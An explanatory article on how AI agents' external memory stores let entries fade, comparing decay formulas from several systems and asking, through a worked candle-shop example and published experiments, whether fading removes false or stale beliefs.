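# Memory decay in AI agents and its effect on false beliefs

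## How an agent's memory works and why designers let it fade

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as generating text. It can place an order, search a database or edit a file, then use the result to choose its next action. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which has a limited length. To let an agent keep information from one week to the next, developers give it an external memory, which stores text outside the model. Each item in this memory is called an *entry* and can be a note, a fact, a summary, a rule or the record of a past task.

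Some memory stores keep every entry. In others, an entry ranks lower the longer it goes unused, until the agent no longer finds it or the program deletes it. Designers took this idea of fading from the psychology of human forgetting, mostly for reasons unrelated to mistakes. But agents do record mistakes, and an agent cannot act on a mistake it no longer retrieves. Anyone choosing or evaluating a memory scheme needs to know how much this side effect helps.

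### The memory cycle

Memory stores differ considerably in design, but they handle entries in much the same way. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes three operations. Formation selects what to keep from what the agent has just received or produced, including tool outputs, reasoning, partial plans and feedback. Evolution adds the new entries to the store, and may merge duplicates, resolve conflicts or discard entries of little use. Retrieval finds the entries relevant to the present situation and puts them into the context window. The agent then acts, and Hu and colleagues write its action as a function of the current observation, the retrieved memory and the task.

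An agent writes entries to its memory, retrieves them and acts, then writes new entries that include its own plans and reasoning. If it has made no new observation about something, the retrieved entry may be its only information on the subject.

Retrieval does not filter out false entries. *MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a memory system for chatbots, converts each turn of conversation and each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then fetches the entries nearest to the current conversation, so a question about candles can return a wrong price as easily as the right one.

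### A wrong price and what grows from it

Suppose an agent runs a small shop. A supplier charges $84 for a case of twelve candles, or $7 a candle, but the agent misreads the invoice and records the price in memory as $48 a case. When stock runs low the next week, the agent retrieves this entry and, without checking the price with the supplier, writes a plan to order twenty cases for $960 and sell each candle for $6, at an expected profit of $2. The twenty cases really cost $1,680, and the shop loses $1 on every candle it sells. The agent saves the plan to memory too. A month later, while reviewing its product lines, it reads the plan and notes that candles earn a 50 percent markup and deserve more shelf space.

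One misread invoice has now produced three false entries. This is called *compounding*. The agent reads a false entry, acts on it or draws a conclusion from it, and writes the result back as a new false entry. Experiments on agents have recorded errors spreading through memory in this way. Such errors are awkward to undo because the third entry does not mention the invoice, so somebody could correct the price and leave both the plan and the note about shelf space unchanged. The chain is easiest to break with a *fresh observation*, which is information that enters memory from the world or a trusted source instead of from the agent's own earlier entries. The supplier's next invoice would be enough if the agent compares it with the note.

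Some designs routinely derive new memory entries from existing ones. In MemoryBank, the language model summarises each day's conversations and then combines the daily summaries into a global one. It builds a description of the user's personality in the same two steps. A misunderstanding on Monday can therefore enter the personality description that the chatbot uses for weeks.

The candle price was wrong when the agent wrote it, but a correct entry can also become false later. If the agent had correctly noted $84 and the supplier had raised the price to $96 in June, the note would have become a *stale entry*, one that was true when written but no longer is. Both kinds of false entry can compound. A misread price stays equally false as it ages, while a correctly recorded price becomes less reliable because the supplier has had more time to change it. If each price has a 2 percent chance of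 changing in any given week, about 8 percent of correctly recorded prices are out of date after four weeks, and about 65 percent after a year.

*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (Observer, 2026) reports that the startup Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a San Francisco storefront with two human employees. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that it had forgotten the staff policy it wrote. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent named Mona. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists among Mona's purchases 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that aren't used in any dish on the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected the limited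 context window, because once old orders drop out of it, the agent has no record of placing them. Neither account of forgetting describes a decay rule, and a full context window is a different mechanism from fading. But the damage came from missing records, and a memory that fades by design can lose records too.

### What a decay rule measures

*Decay*, or fading, is any rule that lowers an entry's priority or deletes it because of age or disuse, without checking whether the entry is true. The program typically gives each entry a *retention*, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at or near 1 and falls over time. Many rules include *strengthening on recall*, which slows an entry's decay each time the agent retrieves it. In MemoryBank, each recall resets the entry's elapsed time to zero and makes its retention fall more slowly afterward.

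Low retention can lead to *down-ranking*, which keeps an entry in the store but makes it less likely to reach the context window. It can also lead to *deletion*, after which the agent can neither retrieve nor restore the entry.

In a rule like MemoryBank's, retention depends on the time since the last recall and the number of recalls. If the false candle price and a true price for tea are written in the same hour and retrieved on the same days, their retention is always identical. If the agent reorders candles weekly and tea twice a year, the false candle price keeps higher retention. More elaborate schemes add other inputs, such as importance, but importance isn't evidence of truth either, since a false belief about the rent is still important.

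### Ebbinghaus and his curve

Designers usually justify the shape of the decline by citing Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who measured his own forgetting in 1879 and 1880. His book *Memory* (1885) describes 163 double tests. In most of them he learned eight series of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite each series twice without error. Between twenty minutes and 31 days later, he relearned the same series and compared the two learning times.

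Ebbinghaus measured memory by "savings", the share of the original work that he was spared when he relearned something. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) give the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn at first and 20 a day later, so the savings are 5 out of 25, or 20 percent. They also repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject, who spent about 70 hours learning and relearning. Their curve resembled the original except at 31 days, where Dros saved about 4 percent and Ebbinghaus had saved 21.

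Ebbinghaus forgot a great deal within the first hour and very little after the first week. He summarised the results in a formula based on the logarithm of time, which he called only a "shorthand statement" of what he had found once, on himself. Zhong and colleagues credit him with an exponential formula instead, under which an entry loses the same proportion of its retention in each equal period. The same attribution appears in *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a forgetting framework tried on records from a China Mobile customer assistant, and in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a memory system for coding agents.

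The two curves have very different shapes. The middle column below gives Ebbinghaus's savings as tabulated by Murre and Dros. The right-hand column is calculated from a single exponential, set to match his figure at one day.

| Time since learning | Ebbinghaus's savings | Exponential matched at one day |
|---|---|---|
| about 20 minutes | 58% | 99% |
| about 1 hour | 44% | 95% |
| about 9 hours | 36% | 67% |
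| 1 day | 34% | 34% |
| 2 days | 28% | 11% |
| 6 days | 25% | 0.1% |
| 31 days | 21% | practically 0% |

Murre and Dros get a good fit from the sum of two exponentials, one fast and one very slow. A single exponential has no slow part, so it predicts that old material is gone at delays where Ebbinghaus still had a fifth of his savings. Zhong and colleagues call their version "exploratory and highly simplified". An engineer may have good reasons to want old entries gone, but those reasons don't come from the human data.

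More fundamentally, Ebbinghaus derived the curve from tests with nonsense syllables, which are neither true nor false. His experiments therefore give no reason to think that mistakes fade sooner than facts.

### Why designers add fading

Zhong and colleagues wanted a chatbot that behaves more like a person. They built MemoryBank for long-term companionship and demonstrated it in SiliconFriend, a chatbot that offers emotional support. They argue that forgetting unimportant matters that are old and seldom recalled makes such a companion "more natural". Forgetting is optional in MemoryBank, which they present as a benefit. Their quantitative test asked the chatbot 194 questions about ten days of simulated conversation with fifteen invented users, to see whether it recalled the relevant memories and answered suitably. Their goals for forgetting did not include removing false memories.

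Bhardwaj, writing about software that helps programmers, gives three practical reasons for letting memories fade: irrelevant entries dilute search results, each stored vector takes up about three kilobytes, and old entries crowd recent ones out of the context window. His test of a forgetting rule followed 170 facts through 30 simulated days, some accessed daily, some every third day and some only once. By the end, the rule had clearly separated the groups, and the facts accessed once were gone. The groups differed in use, importance and number of confirmations, but the test did not take into account whether a fact was true.

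Bhardwaj's system comes closer to judging reliability by making entries from less trusted sources decay faster, up to three times the normal rate for a source with no trust at all. But it rates only the source of an entry and doesn't check the content. The shop's agent was the one that misread the invoice, so if the system trusts that agent fully, the false price decays at the normal rate.

Gu and colleagues, by contrast, want agents to forget partly to remove outdated information and deliberate falsehoods. They give five reasons for forgetting: the resources needed for storage and search, clutter such as greetings and repeated questions, obsolete preferences and facts, security, and privacy. They state that old information can mislead an agent and cause bad decisions. The security risks they list include memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters entries to steer the agent.

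Their scoring rule serves that purpose only loosely. It ranks entries by a weighted sum of content quality (40 percent), business value (30 percent), recency and use (20 percent), and security (10 percent), where dangerous content takes a heavy penalty. Gu and colleagues say that content quality includes factual accuracy, but the scale they applied gives three points for detailed business data, two for moderate detail, one for generic text and none for uninformative text. An entry reading "candles, $48 a case" is specific business data, so it could score three points even if the price is wrong. The framework also allows for user feedback, which might catch a wrong answer, but the score in their experiment doesn't include it. Their results cover storage, query speed and the share of dangerous, sensitive, important and general records that survived, but not the number of stale or false ones.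 Gu and colleagues also criticize deleting the oldest entries first, calling it "fundamentally flawed" because it equates age with irrelevance.

Gu and colleagues meant fading to correct memory in one way, by clearing out stale entries. But none of the three texts justifies fading as a way to remove honest mistakes, such as an invoice that the agent misread and recorded. When these designs deal with conflicting information, they tend to use other mechanisms. Bhardwaj's system has a separate step that can update or supersede an existing entry when a new one arrives, and an earlier version introduced a method for detecting contradictions. Hu and colleagues likewise list resolving conflicts and discarding entries of little use as separate tasks.

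A decay rule corrects false beliefs only by accident, because it removes entries for being old or unused. It has some tendency to remove stale entries, since a recorded price, for example, is more likely to be out of date the older it is. But age is no evidence that an entry was wrong when written, so whether decay removes such entries more often than accurate ones depends on how the agent uses them.

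Two questions remain about such a scheme. The first is whether fading reduces compounding, compared with an *append-only store*, where the agent adds entries and nothing is ever removed. The false candle price would have to fade before the agent plans from it, because the plan, once written, has a later date and fades separately. The second is how much the agent loses when fading removes true entries it still needed and records of past errors that might have kept it from misreading the next invoice.

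## Choosing a decay rule

A designer who wants an agent's memory entries to fade has to choose how to measure time, what slows the fading, and what the program does with faded entries. Each choice affects which false entries disappear. MemoryBank's rule is a good starting point because it fits in one line and later systems kept its form.

### MemoryBank's formula, worked through

Zhong and colleagues calculate an entry's retention as

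R = exp(−t/S)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The variable t is the time since the agent last recalled the entry, or since it wrote the entry if it has never recalled it. S is the entry's strength, which starts at 1. Every recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0. An entry with strength 1 loses half its retention in about 0.7 units of time, and an entry with strength 6 takes about 4.2 units. The lower the retention, the more likely the agent is to forget the entry.

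Zhong and colleagues don't specify the unit of t, so this example uses days. Suppose the shop's agent has recalled the false candle price five times, which brings S to 6, and then doesn't recall it for ten days. Its retention is exp(−10/6), or about 0.19. The agent also wrote down a reliable plumber's phone number ten days ago and has never needed it. S is still 1 for that entry, so its retention is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. The false entry now has roughly 4,000 times the retention of the true one, and would take sixty days of disuse to fall as low.

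The unit of t never changes the order of the same two entries, but it greatly affects how any fixed cut-off treats them. If t is in weeks, their retention is 0.79 and 0.24. If t is in hours, both values are practically zero.

A cut-off also makes the first few days decisive. Suppose the program deletes entries whose retention falls to 0.05 and t is again in days. An entry that the agent never recalls lasts three days, and each recall lets it go three days longer without use. If the agent misreads the candle invoice and doesn't look at the note until the next weekly order, the program deletes the false price before it can affect that order. But if the agent checks the note on each of the first two days, the price can go nine days without use, and weekly orders are then enough to keep it in memory indefinitely.

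### What the clock measures

MemoryBank's clock runs from the last use. So does the clock in *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation in which a language model controlled 25 characters in a small game town. The recency score there is

recency = 0.995^h

where h is the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory. The score falls by about 11 percent a day and halves in just under six days, so after ten days it is still 0.30. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of agent memory, most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring scheme to which this formula belongs.

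A last-use clock measures how recently the agent used an entry, which doesn't show whether the entry is up to date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar rule, with recency equal to exp(−λ·t), where t is the time since last access and λ sets the speed of decay. It lists as a benefit that when old and new information conflict, preferring recent entries favors what is currently true. But it also explains that frequently used entries stay fresh however old they are, which undermines that benefit. Suppose the supplier raises the price of a case from $84 to $96 in June, and the agent adds a new entry but keeps the old, frequently used one. If searches keep returning both entries, each search resets both clocks and their recency is equal. If searches return only the old entry, perhaps because its wording is closer to the agent's usual question, the outdated price has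 the higher recency. A clock that runs from creation would give the new entry the higher recency in both cases.

Several systems, including FadeMem and ScrubJay-MEM, measure an entry's age from its creation (their formulas are given below). Using an entry doesn't reset its age, although in FadeMem it can still strengthen the entry. But scoring by age gives a perfect score to an entry the agent has just created by misreading an invoice, and age also counts against accurate entries that the agent needs every day.

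A decay rule can measure time in interactions instead of hours or days. *DMF* (2026), a memory framework for conversational agents, multiplies an entry's survival score by exp(−λ·n), where n is the number of interactions since the one that produced the entry (a further term, called inertia, modifies this). The argument for this is that if a user paused for an hour, a wall clock would erase memories even though no new information had arrived. Counting interactions also means that the same sequence of messages always produces the same memory state, which makes the system easier to test.

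The argument for decaying memories by turn count is good for facts about the conversation but weak for facts about the world. A shop's supplier can change its prices while nobody is talking to the agent. If the shop closes for August, a turn counter leaves every remembered price at the retention it had in July. A turn counter can also age memories too fast, because a day with hundreds of exchanges ages a note about the rent as much as several quiet weeks would.

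A designer who borrows a formula should check that the clock came with it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a conceptual framework called SSGM for keeping an agent's memory safe as it changes. For fading, they describe a Weibull curve, a standard tool for modeling how long things last:

w = exp(−(t/η)^k)

The weight w corresponds to retention. The scale η is the time at which w has fallen to 0.37, and the shape k sets whether most of the loss comes early or late. Lam and colleagues credit the curve to *LiCoMemory* (2025), but they define t differently. In *LiCoMemory*, t is the gap between the current query and the fact's own timestamp, whereas Lam and colleagues use the time since the entry was last successfully retrieved. Their version therefore penalizes unused facts instead of old ones. An outdated price that is retrieved every week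 would get a low weight under the original rule but a high weight under the adaptation.

If "successful" means that the entry helped the agent complete a task, the clock gives some evidence of the entry's quality. But if it means only that the search found the entry, each weekly retrieval of the false candle price also counts as successful.

LiCoMemory also sets the scale for each search, using the median age of the facts returned. A six-month-old fact can therefore count as old if the other results are from last week, or as recent if they are from last year.

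### The shape of the curve

With k equal to 1, the Weibull curve is an ordinary exponential. A smaller k gives a quick early loss and a long tail, and a larger k gives a slow start followed by a steep fall. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, use both kinds in a single memory. An entry's strength v is

v = v₀·exp(−λ·t^k), with λ = λ₀·exp(−μ·I)

where v₀ is the initial strength, t is the number of days since creation and I is an importance score. The constant λ₀ is the basic decay rate, which they set at 0.1, and μ controls how much importance slows the decline. Important entries go into a long-term layer with a shape of 0.8, and the rest into a short-term layer with a shape of 1.2. The table gives the fraction of initial strength that remains when importance is zero and nothing else intervenes, calculated from the formula, with an ordinary exponential for comparison.

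| Days since creation | Long-term layer (k = 0.8) | Ordinary exponential (k = 1) | Short-term layer (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Wei and colleagues give half-lives of 11.25 days for the long-term layer and 5.02 days for the short-term layer. The long-term figure is a minimum. An entry enters that layer when its importance reaches 0.7 and leaves when it drops below 0.3, so every entry there is important enough to decay more slowly than the table shows.

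The layers can easily separate a false entry from a true one, but the separation can favor either one. FadeMem bases an entry's importance on its relevance to the recent context, how often the agent has accessed it lately, and how new it is. A false candle price scores well on all three in a week when the agent often reorders candles.

Most designers choose the shape and scale of a decay curve by analogy with human memory or by tuning for performance. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) instead fits Weibull curves to how long recorded facts actually last. When a new fact replaces an old one, the old one's lifetime is known exactly. A fact that still stands after sixty days counts as having lasted at least sixty days, and one that the system sees reinforced counts as having lasted at least until then. With enough history, the fitted curve for supplier prices would fall faster than the one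 for supplier addresses.

Basing the decay rate on how long facts last before they are replaced is the soundest approach among the systems here, because the rate then reflects how quickly facts go stale. But uncorrected errors can distort the rate. If the agent misreads an invoice and nobody corrects the entry, the false price looks like a fact that has never needed replacing, so it counts as evidence that prices last a long time.

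### What slows the decline

MemoryBank increases an entry's strength, S, by the same amount with every recall, without limit. If an agent looks up a price every week for a year, S reaches 53. With t in days, the entry's retention then takes 159 days without a recall to fall to 0.05. If the price changes at the end of that year, the old price stays in memory for about five months even if the agent never recalls it again.

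In SuperLocalMemory, Bhardwaj keeps R = exp(−t/S) but computes strength from four inputs:

S = α·log(1 + a) + β·i + γ·c + δ·e

Here a is the number of times the agent has accessed the entry, i is its importance, c is the number of confirmations and e is its emotional salience. Importance and emotional salience run from 0 to 1, the Greek letters are weights, and S can't fall below a set minimum. Because of the logarithm, each access adds less to S than the one before. With Bhardwaj's weight of 2 for accesses, and assuming the logarithm is natural, going from one access to five adds 2.2 to S, while going from 101 to 105 adds less than 0.1. The rule makes entries from distrusted sources decay faster by multiplying the decay rate, 1/S, by 1 + 2(1 − trust), where trust runs from 0 to 1.

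Bhardwaj reports short half-lives, measured in hours. In his simulation, facts accessed every day for a month reached a strength of 11.28, which gives a half-life of 7.8 hours. Such a fact falls to 0.05, the level at which it counts as "forgotten", about 34 hours after its last use. If a programmer stops work at five on Friday, that happens by early Sunday. Facts used every third day reach that level after about 20 hours, long before their next use, so whether they survive depends on when the program runs its deletions. Anyone adopting these settings should check which facts would survive a weekend without use.

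Rana, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Oblivion*, put a ceiling on what use can achieve. Their system groups entries into clusters by topic and gives each cluster a retention of

R = exp(−n/S), with S = (U + F + ε)·T

where n is the number of conversation turns since the agent last accessed the cluster. U stands for how useful the cluster has been and F for how often the agent accesses it, both between 0 and 1. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and T, the "temperature", sets the overall speed. Since U and F can't exceed 1, S can't rise much above twice T. With T at 10, a cluster that scores 0.9 on both measures still has a retention of 0.57 after ten turns of neglect, and one that scores 0.1 on both has less than 0.01.

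Oblivion is also stricter about what counts as use. After each turn, it reinforces only the entries the agent drew on for its response, not those the search returned but the agent ignored. This improves on resetting the clock at every retrieval, because irrelevant entries no longer stay fresh just by turning up in searches. But if the agent uses a false price in an order plan, Oblivion reinforces that too. And because it sets retention for a whole cluster, a false candle price and a true tea price fade together if both are under "suppliers".

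In FadeMem, each access closes only part of the gap between an entry's current strength and 1, and repeated accesses within a recent window close less and less of it. Frequent access also raises the entry's importance, which slows later decay and can move the entry to the long-term layer.

The rules differ in how much and how quickly recalling a memory protects it from decay. Under all of them, recall protects the memories the agent relies on, whether they're true or false.

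**Importance.** The model in *Generative Agents* rates each memory's poignancy from 1 to 10 when it creates the memory. It gives "cleaning up the room" a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8. This works for deciding which events matter to a character, but an error can itself make a memory score higher. If the shop's agent misreads a routine letter from the landlord as an eviction notice, it will give the entry a very high score, when an accurate entry would have scored a 2.

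*Memory Management and Contextual Consistency for Long-Running Low-Code Agents* (2025) has a person supply the equivalent number, a "user utility" value. The score is a weighted sum of this value, relevance to the current task and recency, which decays exponentially from the entry's timestamp. A person can also overrate a false entry but may have seen the invoice, whereas the agent bases its rating on the same reading of the invoice that produced the mistake.

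**Confirmation.** The number of confirmations would be the input most closely tied to truth if every confirmation came from an independent source, but SuperLocalMemory's strength formula uses only the number. In the candle example, the order plan assumes $4 a candle, which agrees with the false price of $48 a case because the agent calculated it from that price. If the program counts the plan as a confirmation, it strengthens the false memory without any independent evidence.

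Repetition has a similar effect in the memory system from *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026), which is built on a graph of people, places, preferences and other items. Before adding an item, the program checks whether the graph already has one with the same label and title, or one with very similar text. If it finds a match, it raises the existing item's access count and updates its last-access time. Restating a false belief therefore protects it. A correction might protect it too, since "candles, $84 a case" and "candles, $48 a case" could well pass for the same item. Unless the program also replaces the old content, the correction would refresh the wrong price.

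FadeMem more directly slows the decay of entries that agree. It finds clusters of similar entries written close together in time, has a language model merge them, and divides the merged entry's decay rate by 1 + log(number of entries). If three entries are enough to trigger a merger, the false price, the plan and the note about shelf space would become a single entry that decays at slightly under half the normal rate. A check then confirms that the merged text preserves the originals' information, which here includes the error. FadeMem also has a separate step in which a newer entry weakens an older one it contradicts, but this would weaken the false price only if a newer entry disagreed with it.

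**Type of content.** Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, took their idea from western scrub jays, which hide both worms and peanuts and stop going back for the worms once enough time has passed for them to rot. Their system, ScrubJay-MEM, estimates how perishable each entry is. An entry's utility is

U = V·exp(−p·t/τ)

where V is a base value, t is the entry's age, p is its perishability between 0 and 1, and τ is the period over which it should stay useful. A language model sorts entries into four types when it stores them and assigns both numbers.

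| Type | Perishability p | Useful period τ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable knowledge | 0.05–0.15 | weeks to months | the user's occupation |
| Procedural | 0.2–0.4 | days to weeks | a coding style preference |
| Task-specific | 0.5–0.7 | hours to days | the current project |
| Ephemeral | 0.8–1.0 | minutes to hours | today's meeting time |

An ephemeral entry with p at 0.9 and τ at four hours has a half-life of about three hours, while stable knowledge with p at 0.1 and τ at sixty days has a half-life of well over a year. This difference makes sense for stale entries, because a record of yesterday's meeting room goes out of date faster than a record of somebody's profession.

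How long an entry that was wrong from the start persists depends on its label. If the model files the candle price as stable knowledge, the mistake could last for years. If it files the price as task-specific, with p at 0.6 and τ at two days, the half-life is a little over two days. When the model fails to return a usable answer, a keyword rule treats entries containing words such as "today" as ephemeral, so a price "as of today" would fade faster than the same price without those words.

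When new information arrives, ScrubJay-MEM uses one call to the language model to revise its estimates of the value, perishability and useful period of related entries. For example, a notice that the supplier now changes its prices monthly could speed up the decay of every price on file, including the false one.

### What happens to an entry that has faded

The mildest form of decay only ranks a memory lower, and its effect depends on how the system combines retention with other factors. *Generative Agents* scales recency, importance and relevance from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weights. The program then puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit. Fading can therefore lower a memory's score by at most one point out of a possible three.

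Suppose the false candle price has a recency of 0, the lowest in the store, an importance of 0.5, and a relevance of 1 because it exactly matches a question about candles. Its total is 1.5. A note from this morning about mopping the floor might have a recency of 1, the highest in the store, but a relevance and importance of 0.1 each, for a total of 1.2. The false price ranks higher, so the agent reads it.

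LiCoMemory multiplies a fact's similarity to the query by its decay weight instead of adding the two, so a weight near zero brings the final score near zero however well the fact matches. *Not All Memories Age the Same* also multiplies, but raises each factor to an adjustable power so a designer can set how much freshness matters relative to relevance. Multiplying suits a designer who wants decay to keep old entries out of the context window. Adding is better if decay only needs to break ties between equally relevant entries.

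Oblivion makes entries harder to retrieve but never erases them from its permanent store. Entries in a neglected cluster rank lower in searches, and the program is more likely to drop them from the small buffer that the agent works with. They can come back because searches still cover the whole store. Rana and colleagues want entries to remain recoverable because one that looks useless now may matter when circumstances change. But a matching question can also bring back a false entry after months of neglect. Keeping everything does, however, let the agent recover true entries that faded by mistake, and anyone investigating an error can still find where it began.

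SuperLocalMemory sorts entries into five states by retention. An entry is active while its retention is above 0.8, warm down to 0.5, cold down to 0.2 and archived down to 0.05. At 0.05 or below, it is "forgotten" and the program deletes it. The design also reduces the precision of an entry's vector as its retention falls, from 32 bits per number when active to 2 bits in the archive, which makes the entry a poorer match in searches. However, the current release stores every vector at full precision by default.

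Lam and colleagues' framework either prunes or archives an entry when its weight falls below a freshness threshold, and they don't specify which. The agent sees the same thing in both cases, but a later investigator can recover far more if entries are archived.

FadeMem deletes entries whose strength drops below a threshold, and also those that have been dormant for more than a set number of days. ScrubJay-MEM deletes entries at the end of each session but spares hubs, which are entries with strong links to others that are still useful. This exception is meant to keep the network of memories connected, but it can also preserve false beliefs. If an agent derives a plan and a product review from a false price, this compounding makes the price a hub, because the new entries are on the same subject and closely linked to it. They can then keep the false price in the store as long as they stay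 fresh.

Bhandari and colleagues warn that their system could silently drop medical, financial or safety-critical content that the model had mislabeled as ephemeral. They recommend treating the perishability score as advice and applying an explicit retention policy before deleting any sensitive material.

Rusu and colleagues score each item with a weighted sum and, every 400 conversation turns, delete items that score below 0.10. Recency counts for 35 percent of the score, and its value halves every 90 days after the last access. The number of accesses counts for 25 percent. Links to other items and age in turns count for 20 percent each, and the value for age halves every 1,000 turns. If each part runs from 0 to 1, an old item with no links and no recorded accesses lasts about 163 days. But an item that scores 0.5 for its links gets 0.10 from those alone, so it is never deleted, however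 old or unused it is. Before using a weighted sum, a designer should check whether any single part can prevent deletion on its own.

### Which false entries survive

If a decay rule strengthens entries when they are recalled, an agent that builds on a false entry also keeps it from fading. Such a rule therefore tends to delete false entries that have done no harm yet and keep those the agent already uses regularly, which are usually the ones most in need of correction. The deletions still have some value. A wrong note about a tax deadline that the agent consults once a year could be expensive, and the rule may delete it before it causes a mistake.

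The table sets out how each rule sorts false entries, going by its formula alone.

| Rule | Clock | What slows fading | End state | False entries it removes first | False entries it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues: MemoryBank | time since last recall | recall | growing chance of being forgotten | never recalled | often recalled |
| *Generative Agents* | game hours since last retrieval | retrieval; importance also raises rank | lower rank only | none; unused and trivial ones rank low | important-looking or closely matching the query |
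| Wei and colleagues: FadeMem | days since creation | importance, access, merging | deletion | unimportant or dormant | often used, or merged with entries that repeat them |
| Bhardwaj: SuperLocalMemory | hours since last access | access, importance, confirmation, emotion | lower precision, then deletion | used once, or from distrusted sources | used daily or "confirmed" by the agent's own notes |
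| Lam and colleagues: SSGM | time since last successful retrieval | retrieval | pruning or archive | long unused | regularly retrieved |
| Bhandari and colleagues: ScrubJay-MEM | age | stable content type | deletion, except for hubs | labeled ephemeral | labeled stable, or linked to fresh entries |
| Rana and colleagues: Oblivion | turns since last access to the cluster | usefulness, frequency | harder to reach, never deleted | none; those in neglected clusters rank low | in clusters the agent uses often |
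| Rusu and colleagues: *Selective Forgetting* | days since last access, plus age in turns | access, repetition, links | deletion | old, isolated and unused | often repeated or well connected |

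## What experiments show about fading and errors

According to the formulas, when a decay rule strengthens entries on recall, the false entries it removes should mostly be ones the agent wasn't using. The rule should therefore save a lot of space but do little for accuracy. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, reported in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They took three agents through long sequences of tasks and varied the rules for writing and deleting entries. Their results fit the prediction, but they never tried fading on an agent that stores everything it does, the setup in which false entries were most common.

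### How errors spread through three agents' memories

In these experiments, each memory entry records a past task and what the agent did. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the entries for the most similar past tasks and uses them as worked examples. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. It had 2,392 questions and retrieved four entries for each. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It had 2,000 tasks and retrieved one entry for each. CIC-IoT Agent identifies types of attack from the traffic data of internet-connected devices. It had 1,200 tasks and retrieved three entries for each. AgentDriver started with 180 entries, and EHRAgent and CIC-IoT Agent started with 100 each. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

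Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for adding entries to an agent's memory. One kept the starting entries and added nothing, and another stored everything. The other two stored only results that passed a filter. The coarse filter used a language model to judge each result. The strict filter compared each result with the known right answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

Storing everything gave the lowest score for all three agents. The health-record agent answered 13.0 percent of questions correctly, compared with 16.9 percent with the fixed store. The driving agent succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.5 percent with the fixed store. For intrusion detection, the difference was a quarter of a percentage point. The strict filter gave the best scores, with 38.9 percent for health records, 50.9 percent for driving and 63.3 percent for intrusion detection.

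To measure the harm from errors in memory, Xiong and colleagues compared each driving run with an error-free run, which used the same past tasks as examples but gave the correct path for each instead of the one the agent had planned. The error-free run did better at first. Its lead kept growing when the agent stored everything or used the coarse filter, but with the strict filter the agent overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks. In *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides about the work for a Japanese study group, Ida (2026) guesses that this happened because the "correct" paths are human reference paths, which aren't necessarily the best ones.

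Compounding would produce a widening gap, but the gap doesn't prove that one error led to the next. The store began with correct entries and filled up with the agent's own work, so the share of flawed examples would have grown even if every mistake had arisen independently. Two other findings make compounding the likely explanation for at least part of the gap. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents' answers tended to resemble the stored answer too. And when Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving agent's starting entries, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it added no new entries.

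Xiong and colleagues don't count the false entries, but their totals allow an estimate. The health-record agent that stored everything started with 100 entries, ended with 2,411, and answered about 312 questions correctly, so around 2,000 entries must have recorded a wrong answer. With the coarse filter, it ended with 1,881 entries and answered about 750 questions correctly, so at least 1,031 entries, or 55 percent of the store, were false. The same calculation gives almost no false entries for the strict filter.

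A store built with the coarse filter can still be useful. The health-record agent scored 31.4 percent with it, nearly twice its score with 100 correct entries, presumably because a larger store is more likely to contain a task similar to the current one. The driving agent scored lower with the coarse filter (37.0 percent) than with its fixed store (40.5 percent).

### Deleting what the agent doesn't use

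Xiong and colleagues then added deletion. Their first rule simplifies the kind of forgetting that MemoryBank introduced. At regular intervals, the program counts how often the agent has retrieved each entry during the latest period and deletes entries whose count is at or below a cut-off. For the health-records agent, it deleted entries that hadn't been retrieved in the last 200 tasks. For the other two agents, it deleted entries retrieved at most once in the last 300. This decay rule, called "disuse deletion" here, measures time in tasks.

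The second rule, *outcome-based deletion*, removed entries whose past use had led to poor results, as judged by the same evaluator that filtered what was written to memory. Once the agent had retrieved an entry about five times, the program averaged the results of the tasks that had used it. With the strict filter, for instance, it deleted a health-record entry if no more than 70 percent of those tasks had turned out right. A third rule combined the other two.

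The table gives each agent's accuracy or success rate, with the number of entries in the store in brackets.

| Filter and evaluator | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | none | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.04% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Coarse | disuse | 30.30% (379) | 36.39% (426) | 59.58% (163) |
| Coarse | outcome-based | 32.04% (1,818) | 34.02% (1,019) | 53.08% (1,115) |
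| Coarse | combined | 29.52% (377) | 35.63% (372) | 53.83% (160) |
| Strict | none | 38.89% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |
| Strict | disuse | 39.04% (302) | 50.94% (467) | 61.83% (148) |
| Strict | outcome-based | 42.65% (784) | 51.81% (846) | 67.67% (755) |
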